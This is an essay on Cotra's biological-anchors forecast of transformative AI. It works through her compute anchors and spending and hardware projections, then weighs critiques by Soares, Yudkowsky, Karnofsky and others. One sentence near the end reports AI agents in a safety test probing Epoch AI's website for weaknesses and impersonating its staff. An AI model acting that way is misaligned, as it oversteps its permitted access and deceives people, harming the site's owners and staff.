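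For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what AlphaStar used. She then raised this a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, partly because models already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3, for example, had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. In a crude later comparison, Hilton and colleagues found that a network needed 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 play as a person. Babies may also be born with built-in advantages, such as a readiness to recognize faces or learn a language. And a lifetime of learning seemed to Cotra more like manufacturing a brain than running one, which she thought justified a larger increase. On the boldest reading of Soares's claim, even the original 10²⁴ FLOP would be more than enough.

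The evolution anchor starts about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, when the first neurons probably appeared. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. For comparison, the brains of all humans alive today perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in total. She expected researchers to be more efficient than natural selection, but left the figure unadjusted, partly because she might have undercounted. The figure includes only the computation in nervous systems, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises the question of whether simulating the animals' environment might take more.

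### Ruling out the cheapest answers

Some of these ranges included amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020, which Cotra thought were unlikely to be enough. AlphaStar's training run took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a transformative model had needed only that much computation, or even a few orders of magnitude more, she would have expected some company to have already trained one, or at least built something with a huge economic impact.

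She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero. She left the probabilities of requirements above 10²⁷ FLOP unchanged and reduced those in between on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5%.

People who expected transformative AI within about five years told Cotra that she had too much faith in markets. She admitted to Filan that she was "sort of" ruling out their view in advance, though not absolutely. The rapid progress of AI in 2020 could also count against the highest estimates, since it would be somewhat surprising if a transformative model needed 15 more orders of magnitude of compute. The fact that nobody had trained such a model is evidence only about the methods people knew. An undiscovered method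 might need just 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cotra's forecast allows later algorithms to bring the requirement below 10²³.

### How Cotra chose the weights

Each weight is a judgment of how likely the anchor's range is to describe the least computation that would be enough. Cotra began with the evolution anchor, the highest, and put the chance that 2020 methods would need more computation than it predicts at 10%. She thought 25% would be defensible, but didn't see how anyone could justify 50%. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than ancestral brains performed in one second, yet it was far more capable than the first tiny animals with neurons. Evolution was also wasteful, because populations grew as large as their environment could support, regardless of how much computation that used, and luck often decided which animals reproduced.

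Cotra gave an 80% chance that the training compute estimated by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. She considered the long horizon a natural default but probably an overestimate, since it assumes researchers will find no shortcuts. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected some shortcuts to work. The short horizon got 20%, partly because several researchers thought that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the training compute.

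The three anchors that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, so the 50% mark falls in the medium-horizon range. Cotra told Filan that weighting all the anchors equally gave a similar median date, but changed the chances of transformative AI in the next five or ten years quite a lot. Most of the criticism she had received was about the weights. Some people thought the lifetime anchor was about right, and others thought that nothing requiring much less compute than evolution would work.

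## From required compute to a date

To estimate when a transformative model could be trained, Cotra forecast how much effective compute a single developer could buy in each year up to 2100, based on the price of computation, the most anyone would spend on one training run, and the gain from better algorithms. She then compared this forecast with her range of training requirements. Her best guess gave a 10% chance that the training run would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. She spent much less time on the three inputs to the forecast than on the compute requirement, and she encouraged readers to put in their own numbers.

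### The price of computation

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra's reference machine was the V100 graphics chip, which rented for about $1 an hour. At full speed it could perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, but developers usually got only about a third of that. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by 2025, and the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years after that.

This rate was a compromise between two trends. Computing power per dollar had doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but from 2008 to 2018 each doubling took three to four years. Cotra thought the recent trend was more informative, but she didn't want to extend a ten-year slowdown over a period several times as long. The faster trend had lasted longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware technology. A technical adviser also told her that the V100's successor, the A100, fit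 a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim sets out where the improvement might come from. Over about 20 years, better transistors could contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. If chip designs then changed more slowly, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more units, sell the same products for longer and gain from economies of scale, each of which could contribute another factor of 2. Multiplied together, these factors give 144, or a doubling about every 2.8 years.

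Cotra assumed that progress would level off at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, about six orders of magnitude above her 2025 figure. At the rate of improvement she assumed, reaching that level takes a little over 50 years. She called her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of her estimates, because she hadn't interviewed any hardware experts, and she trusted them only until about 2040. In 2022 she raised her 2025 estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, because the A100 chip was better than she had assumed, large companies paid less than the public rental price, and developers had learned to use more of a chip's full speed.

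### The most anyone will spend

The most expensive training run in a published paper at the time was AlphaStar's, which cost roughly $1 million. Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, which meant the record would double every six months. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) collects Cotra's reasons for this forecast and for what she expected afterward.

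Suppose a company has already spent $1 billion on a training run and believes that a larger one could produce a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Cotra thought a company of that size might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion. She guessed that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take much of this, leaving about $100 billion for computation in the final run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling about every 2.25 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, though Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5.

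Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so Cotra set a limit based on earlier megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Cotra supposed that AI might attract 1% of GDP a year for five years, and that a fifth of the money would pay for the final training run. The limit on a single run is therefore 1% of one year's GDP in the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. For the United States in 2020, the limit would have been about $210 billion.

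### The gain from algorithms

Cotra gave each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit:

| Anchor | Years for the requirement to halve | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 3 | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 2 | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 2 | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 2 | 100,000-fold |

Cotra assumes slower improvement for the low anchors because, if 2020 methods were already close to training a transformative model, they would have less inefficiency left to remove. She adapted the rates of improvement mainly from a study of image classifiers, and spent less time on the estimates than on any other major part of the model.

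### The medium-horizon anchor, worked through

The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight in the forecast, and its median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At 2020 prices, that much computation would have cost $300 quadrillion, or about 14,000 times the annual output of the United States. The table applies Cotra's rates from 2025 onward, with M for money, P for operations per dollar and A for the algorithmic gain.

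| Year | M | P | A | M × P × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 32 | 7 × 10³⁰ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 181 | 8 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10³⁴ |

Effective compute passes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2044. By then spending has been at its limit for about two years, and the algorithmic gain is close to its limit. In the table, each quantity grows at full speed until it hits its limit. Cotra's curves flatten gradually, as Heim notes, and using them would make the date a little later.

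### The output

Each anchor is a range of compute requirements. For a given year, Cotra's model calculates the share of each range that is affordable, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds the results across anchors. The best-guess version gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 18% by 2036, 46% or 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI explains that Cotra rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

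Cotra also published an aggressive and a conservative version, with medians of about 2040 and 2090. In the conservative version, for example, the largest training run of 2025 costs $300 million instead of $1 billion.

All of these dates are for when somebody could afford the training run. One later estimate is that engineering, training and deploying the model might take up to four more years. Cotra thought her model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could delay it. She thought it understated the chance in the long term, because researchers would probably have found routes by then that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

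Alexander tried his own numbers in *Biological Anchors*. He dropped the genome anchor and weighted the others equally, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, and lowered economic growth to 2%. He also assumed that the price of computation halves every 3.5 years and the compute requirement every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift makes the forecast look more robust than it is, because his changes partly offset each other. Faster algorithmic progress and more weight on the lifetime anchor make the date earlier, while lower spending and slower price declines make it later.

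Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which included three questions close to those inputs. Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. They expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double every 8.4 years after that. Using these figures with Cotra's compute requirements moves the median to about 2090. The slower growth in spending makes the largest difference.

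### The chance by 2070

The year 2070 matters because Carlsmith and Soares both gave probabilities for it. In Cotra's best guess, the chance of transformative AI reaches 50% in 2052 and 75% in about 2085. A straight line between those points gives 64% for 2070, but her curve rises faster at first, which is consistent with the "more than 65%" that Carlsmith quotes from her model. His own estimate of around 65% relied on her work, so it doesn't independently support that number.

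Soares gave an 85% chance that the technology would arrive by 2070, leaving a 15% chance that it would not, less than half of Carlsmith's 35%. Cotra's best guess doesn't reach 85% even by 2100, partly because she reserved a 10% chance that the required compute would exceed all of her anchors. To agree with Soares, she would have needed to lower her highest estimates of the required compute as well as move the median.

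This disagreement explains little of the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's conclusions. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares multiplies his 85% by two further probabilities of 95% each and gets a 77% chance of catastrophe, about 15 times Carlsmith's 5%. Replacing his 85% with Carlsmith's 65% would still give 59%. Soares gave no probability for an earlier year, so we also can't tell how far apart they were about 2030 or 2040.

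The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith much more than Soares did. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median was 13% for AGI and 3.75% for transformative AI, which the survey defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. They evidently had doubts about more than chip prices and budgets.

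### How many years a factor of ten is worth

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a requirement ten times smaller becomes affordable

1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years sooner.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, puts the annual growth Cotra expected at 3.6-fold and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. A tenfold increase takes about 1.8 years at the expected rate and about one year at the actual rate. In the medium-horizon table, effective compute grows more slowly, by 2.6-fold a year between 2025 and 2040, so a tenfold increase takes 2.4 years.

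This rule lets us convert Soares's first reason into years. A model a tenth the size Cotra assumed would need 60 times less training compute, which brings the date forward by 3.2 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one. A model a hundredth the size would need 4,000 times less, which brings the date forward by 6.5 or 3.5 years. On the boldest reading of Soares's claim, training would need only 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation in a human lifetime, which would have cost about $10 million in 2020.

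The rule works only while growth continues at the same rate. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis of AI hardware, estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows 3.55-fold a year while budgets are rising, but would grow only 1.4-fold a year once budgets stopped rising. Without better algorithms, a tenfold gain would then take almost seven years instead of less than two.

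Cotra's model slows down in the same way, so underestimating the compute requirement shifts the date more than overestimating it by the same factor. For the medium-horizon anchor, a requirement ten times smaller than her median moves the date from 2044 to 2041, but one ten times larger moves it to 2051, because spending and algorithms have reached their limits by then.

### How wide the answer should be

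Cotra's distribution of compute requirements puts some probability on everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Matthew Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, called the report the most useful and comprehensive he had seen, but doubted that it should make anyone much less uncertain. Before 2020 he had thought that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he still thought so after reading it.

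How many years such a range covers depends on how fast effective compute grows. Growing by 20 orders of magnitude takes 36 years at 3.6-fold a year and 137 years at 1.4-fold. The forecast is therefore only as precise as its growth rates. Barnett's main complaint was that Cotra used a single number for each rate, so the final probabilities didn't reflect her uncertainty about prices, spending and algorithms. She did show how the result changed under other assumptions, and Barnett acknowledged that Cotra's claims were modest.

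He also thought her price forecast was too optimistic. He expected the price of computation to keep halving every three to four years, or to fall more slowly as chips approached physical limits, and thought there was only about a 20% chance of a lasting return to faster progress. A commenter from the chip industry added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25 years. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost more than the world's annual output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that factories had become more productive as they became more expensive, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly steady. The price of computation for AI can also fall faster than the general price, because developers can use specialized chips and less precise arithmetic.

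Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out to him but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. He thought computation would probably become so plentiful this century that even quite high estimates of the requirement would be met. Barnett answered that this conclusion, too, depends mainly on the assumed fall in prices. With Cotra's conservative inputs, the computation in the evolution anchor is still well out of reach in 2100.

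Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made the same criticism of the growth rates but expected earlier dates. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he calls the model overconfident because it treats growth rates as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". In the medium-horizon example, the median requirement is 7.9 orders of magnitude more compute than a developer can afford in 2025. Closing that gap takes about 19 years at 2.6-fold annual growth, 14 years at 3.6-fold and less than 8 years at 10.7-fold. An error in the growth rate changes the time needed to cross every order of magnitude in the gap, unlike an error in the requirement, which adds or removes a fixed number of them.

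Hobbhahn's version shows both effects together. He assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the required compute every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's operations per second instead of ten times as many. He also gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. His median was about 2036, even though he expected slower hardware progress than Cotra did. A more aggressive set of inputs gave about 2032. Because he kept the growth rates fixed in these versions too, he widened his personal forecast by hand, giving it a median of about 2041 and a 25% chance of a date after 2058. By December 2023 he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier and thought he had probably been wrong about hardware.

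Barnett expected that allowing for uncertain growth rates and slower hardware progress would make the forecast wider and later. But a commenter on his post pointed out that extra uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely. If Cotra had allowed for growth much faster or much slower than her best guess, her probability that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030 would have been higher than 8%.

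## Does human-level intelligence need as much compute as a brain?

Soares gave no argument for expecting human-level intelligence from less than human-level compute. He may have meant that a machine can match a person while performing fewer operations per second than a brain. Yudkowsky has argued for that claim at length, and the models of 2026 give it some support. If Soares instead meant that a machine can learn with fewer total operations than a brain performs while growing up, the evidence so far is against him. Carlsmith didn't answer the point directly. Elsewhere in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares named brain-level hardware as a possible hurdle on the way to AGI, but wrote that it had "always been an open question" how much of a barrier it was and what the relevant quantity was.

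### What each reading changes in the formula

In Cotra's formula for training compute, F × H × K × P^α, F is running compute and P is the number of parameters. Suppose Soares meant running compute, and that a hundredth of Cotra's figure is enough. F then falls from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second, a tenth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Cotra derives the number of parameters from F, so P also falls a hundredfold, from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹². The smaller model needs

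1,700 × (3 × 10¹²)^0.8 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ examples

instead of 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 40 times fewer. If each example lasts one subjective second, training takes 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 6.5 × 10³⁰. The saving is 100 × 40, or 4,000-fold. Under the newer scaling laws, in which data grows in proportion to parameters, it is 10,000-fold.

Even a mild version of the claim matters, because Cotra set F at ten times the brain's compute. A model that ran on as much compute as a brain would take about 60 times less computation to train than her central estimate.

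Soares may have meant the total computation over a human lifetime. A brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 32. Training Cotra's brain-sized model takes 6.5 million times as many, even if each example lasts only one subjective second. The model's higher running compute accounts for only a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 650,000 comes from experience, because the model processes 6.5 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds of data, while a 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. To match the lifetime figure, a machine would have to learn from far less experience. Making it smaller would not be enough, since the model with a hundredth of the running compute still takes 1,600 human lifetimes' worth of computation to train.

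### Why a machine might need fewer operations

Brains evolved under limits that engineers don't face. A larger brain needs more food, makes an animal less mobile and makes birth more dangerous. A longer childhood gives the animal more chances to die before it reproduces. But these limits don't clearly support Soares's claim, because they also favored brains that get as much as possible out of a small size and a short education, which would make the brain hard to outperform. The slowness and noisiness of the brain's materials give his claim stronger support.

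Yudkowsky (2021) bases much of his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* on these materials. The essay is a dialogue between himself and invented versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He confidently predicts that people who really knew what they were doing could build a mind at least as powerful as a human's using fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use.

Yudkowsky begins with speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and most fire far more slowly. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does at the speed of perception takes at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A computer chip can perform a billion sequential steps a second. It can imitate 1,000 simultaneous operations by doing them in turn, but 1,000 slow processors can't in general speed up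 a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky imagines building a word processor on a computer that manages only 100 steps a second. It might need a billion processors, mostly looking up stored results, even though word processing doesn't inherently require much computation.

Similarly, neurons could presumably add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but they would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors, because synapses are noisy.

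Yudkowsky also compares the brain's energy efficiency with that of ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel. After more than 1.5 billion years of evolution, ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient, but he estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of thermodynamics require. General intelligence evolved much more recently than neurons, so he concludes that the brain's "software" can't be even 1% efficient.

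The argument from energy is the weakest of these, because it concerns the energy used per operation, while Soares's claim concerns the number of operations. A brain could waste energy on every operation without performing unnecessary ones. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also rejects the energy figure, and Jacob Cannell, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thought that brains already operate near the physical limits for practical conventional computers. The argument from speed is better, but neural networks also do most of their arithmetic in parallel. Speed would lower Cotra's figure only if developers found designs that relied more on long chains of steps.

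Yudkowsky's argument also concerns what is possible, which may be very different from what the first builders of AGI will manage. As his standard for how far progress can go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. He is much less sure about the first AGI. He writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that its builders might use less hardware than a human brain or more, and that we can't even call the two equally likely. Soares went further and said what he expected.

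Karnofsky took the 1% remark to mean that AGI would run on software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says he wouldn't bet on that for AGI built in the coming decades, whatever may be possible in principle. Software 100 times as efficient as the brain's would need 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second, a thousandth of Cotra's figure, and her formula would then estimate about 250,000 times less training compute.

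### Twenty watts and Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that the brain's operation count doesn't help forecast AGI, whether AGI turns out to need more operations or fewer. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know how brains and chips use energy, and they use it so differently that the comparison is obviously useless. He thinks comparing their computation looks more sensible only because we know so little about how brains compute.

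Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose, if that use were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and if machines had reached insect-like abilities at around insect-like levels of power. He thinks computation is related to ability in this way. He also thinks scientists are more likely to match the brain's efficiency with computation than its efficiency with energy. This is a fair answer to the comparison with watts, but it relies on models and insects having roughly similar abilities at similar levels of computation, and the report's evidence for that was thin.

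Yudkowsky thinks Cotra repeated a mistake of Moravec's, using a different biological quantity. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but AGI didn't follow. In Yudkowsky's view, the date AGI arrives depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the available hardware. Yudkowsky expects new methods to make Cotra's figures irrelevant as well.

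Several readers objected to this account of Moravec. After one of them pointed to later dates in Moravec's work, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998. Christiano called this uncharitable and thought Yudkowsky had probably misread Moravec. He cited a passage where Moravec expects $10 million supercomputers to reach the necessary speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. Christiano took the forecast to fall between those dates. Kokotajlo, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting, reported that another reader had found a section in Moravec's 1988 book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028.

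If Christiano and Kokotajlo are right, Moravec's forecast hasn't failed yet. Karnofsky, who expected transformative AI around 2060, thought that even a prediction of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for 1988, when most people would have said AI was nowhere close. Moravec's forecast is therefore poor evidence that the method never works. But if his estimate of the brain's computing power was about right, computers fast enough to run a human-level mind have existed since 2008, and for many years nobody had a suitable program to run on them.

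### Birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough. Evolution would still have produced brains like ours, because a brain ten times larger would severely reduce an animal's chances of survival. Selection was also already acting on millions of animals over millions of generations, so finding clever refinements took little extra search.

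Kokotajlo compares the debate with a hypothetical one about flying machines in the late 1800s. A skeptic could have pointed out that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or steered without crashing, and that evolution had taken billions of generations to produce them. An optimist could have answered that the main requirement was an engine as powerful for its weight as a bird's muscles. Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for historical engines, and the optimist would have been right. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with an engine close to bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

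More power also makes design easier. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine wouldn't have flown even with an engine 100 times stronger, but somebody with such an engine could have flown with a very crude design. Kokotajlo expects that a working AI design will likewise get easier to find as networks and training runs grow. On this analogy, the point to watch for is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. He calls the precedent weak evidence, and the engine data also had gaps. He would like to see a study of other inventions that have counterparts in nature.

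Kokotajlo's argument supports Soares's conclusion more than his reason for it. Cotra's forecast could be very conservative even if machines need more compute than people do. If the lifetime anchor is right, the forecast is much too late. But airplanes arrived only once engines matched bird muscle, and they use energy less efficiently than birds. Kokotajlo's example is similarly a network ten times the size of his brain, trained for ten times as long. With Carlsmith's figure for the brain, that is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for 10¹⁰ seconds, or 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times what a brain performs in the lifetime Cotra considers.

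### How much experience a machine needs

The main evidence against a low figure for training compute is that the neural networks of 2020 learned from far more data than people do. This was one of Cotra's reasons for raising the lifetime anchor a thousandfold, and it is why her other anchors require so many training examples. But she set running compute at ten times the brain's because of how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed, not because of how much data they needed. A network that needs a lot of data to learn may still take little compute to run once trained, so the data gap counts against Soares mainly if he meant training compute.

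Kokotajlo distinguishes a bad form of this argument from a good one. The bad form is that people learn from much less data than machines do, that this ability is very important to people, and that nobody knows how to give it to a machine. But a machine may not need the ability, just as airplanes fly without the energy efficiency that birds need to survive. The good form requires showing that transformative AI must learn as efficiently as a person, and that developers won't soon discover how to make it do so.

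Both claims are plausible. Developers can collect plenty of data on call-center work or truck driving, but transformative AI would have to do things like manage companies and design new chips. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes at such work, and its skills might be out of date by the time it acquired them. As for the second claim, researchers had tried for decades to make machines learn more efficiently. Larger networks learn from less data, but if that trend continued, networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still learn less efficiently than people.

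Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but wasn't ready to accept it. He hadn't checked its factual claims and suspected that some were false. He also thought that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency, or that nobody would soon learn to control an aircraft.

### Does the brain give an upper bound?

Human brains exist, so general intelligence can't require more computation than they perform, provided someone has the right software. It is much less clear whether this limits what developers will need in practice. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy asks whether Cotra's calculation gives at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky replies that it assumes a brain-sized network of the kind she describes would work at all, which he thinks is probably false. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled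 up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If that were true, extra compute would be wasted and the estimate would not be an upper bound.

Yudkowsky's invented Open Philanthropy then objects that if the method might never work, he can't also say that a forecast based on it is predictably too late. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates his two objections. He thinks that the method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and, for reasons of his own, that Cotra's dates are too late. Soares's remark is closer to the second objection, since calling an estimate conservative assumes that it measures the right thing.

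Mark Xu and Vanessa Kosoy, two AI alignment researchers, discussed the bound in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Kosoy doubted that extra hardware could make up for old methods, and asked whether chatbots like Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which more compute improves it, beyond which the returns fall off steeply. He thought new algorithms help largely by extending this range, so that performance can keep growing with compute as it did before.

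Kosoy pointed out that the brain's compute could be treated as an upper bound on what human-level intelligence needs if researchers always find a good algorithm soon after they have enough compute to use it. In that case, if evolution found the best algorithm for the amount of compute a brain uses, machines will match the brain when they have that much compute. If evolution found a worse one, they will match it sooner. The argument fails if evolution could find algorithms that humans can't.

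But the argument doesn't determine which biological quantity to use. Computers had already passed Moravec's figure for the brain, the lifetime anchor implied a very near date, and the evolution anchor implied a distant one. Kosoy thought Xu's model didn't justify the anchors to which Cotra gave the most weight. Those anchors assume that a brain-sized network trained with modern algorithms would perform like a brain. Modern algorithms might stop being useful before networks reach that size, and their replacements might need a quite different amount of compute.

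Xu agreed that the hard part was estimating the original requirement. He said this estimate might go wrong in the same way as an estimate of how many watts AGI would need with 1950 technology. Kokotajlo replied that people can use Cotra's method without relying on the brain-sized networks, by entering their own probabilities for the compute requirement. He thought 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 algorithms, and said Cotra gave this about a 50% chance.

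The evolution anchor seems the safest upper bound, because natural selection did produce intelligence once, but it is far too high to show that Soares was wrong. The lifetime anchor is low enough to be relevant to his objection. However, a person starts learning with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so the lifetime anchor is an upper bound only if developers can build something that learns equally well.

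### Setting limits on the date

Karnofsky replied that critics wanted a best guess, which Cotra's method doesn't provide. A climate model's result is a best guess because the model is meant to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter. Karnofsky didn't expect anyone to build transformative AI in a single giant training run like the one she describes. He thought it more likely that narrow systems would prove useful, attract money, data and researchers, and gradually take on broader work until some combination of them could automate enough of science and technology.

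He used her estimates to decide which probabilities were reasonable:

| Transformative AI by | His probability | The range he found easy to sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

Karnofsky gives the 2060 figure because he expects that developers will by then be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and will have had 40 years to solve other problems. Soares's 85% for 2070 is somewhat higher than Karnofsky could easily sympathize with, since a straight line between Karnofsky's upper limits for 2060 and 2100 gives 79% for 2070. But Soares was forecasting AGI by his own definition.

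Adam Shimi, who commented on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, objected that evolution and human research search for intelligence in such different ways that we can infer little about how much compute one needs from how much the other needs. Karnofsky answered that this difference doesn't refute the guess that research will need no more compute than evolution did. He acknowledged that the comparison was loose and relied on intuitions that not everyone shares.

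The bounding reply supports the method's usefulness, but it also supports much of Soares's objection, because an upper bound is conservative by design. Cotra accepted that her probabilities should be too low if the giant training run would work, because developers might find a cheaper route first. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low. She nevertheless treated the result as a "rough central estimate", since other considerations pointed toward later dates. Karnofsky added that he and Cotra moved their forecasts later because they felt that such a striking claim carried a burden of proof. He also said that Cotra's report contained no argument that should change the mind of someone who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

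### The models of 2026 beside the brain

Developers of the leading models generally don't publish their sizes, so any comparison with the brain is rough. *Hostages* puts today's largest networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, and the table uses the higher figure. For running the model, it assumes two operations per parameter per word and a speed of four words a second, about as fast as a person reads. For training, it assumes 20 words of data per parameter and three times as much computation per word as for running the model.

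| | A network with 10¹² parameters | Biological figure | Cotra's figure for a transformative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Running compute, FLOP per subjective second | 8 × 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |
| Training compute, FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ by age 32 | 10²⁸ (lifetime), 10³¹ (short horizon), 3 × 10³⁴ (medium), 10³⁸ (long) |

Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which would lower both compute figures. Many developers train on more than 20 words per parameter, which would raise the training figure, perhaps to 10²⁷ FLOP.

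By this estimate, a leading model runs on less than 1% as much compute as a brain. The comparison somewhat understates the model's compute use, because models now often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A brain performs about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in a minute of thought, as many as the model in the table uses to process 30,000 words. The model still uses less compute than a minute of human thought on any problem it solves in fewer words.

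The abilities of such models are hard to reconcile with the idea that ability depends on brain size. A network with 10¹² parameters has about as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, yet models write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. In October 2026, during an outside company's safety test, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Cotra checked her estimates by comparing models with animals, and if models are more capable than animals with brains of a similar size, she probably overestimated how large a transformative model must be. Models are clearly more capable in language, programming and mathematics, though mice are still better at much of what they do, such as finding their way through undergrowth.

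Cotra expected small models to be useful. In 2020 she thought that networks trained on short tasks could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do. Her examples included customer service, routine coding and the work of personal and research assistants. Useful small models would therefore contradict her report only if they could also do the work she thought required a brain-sized network.

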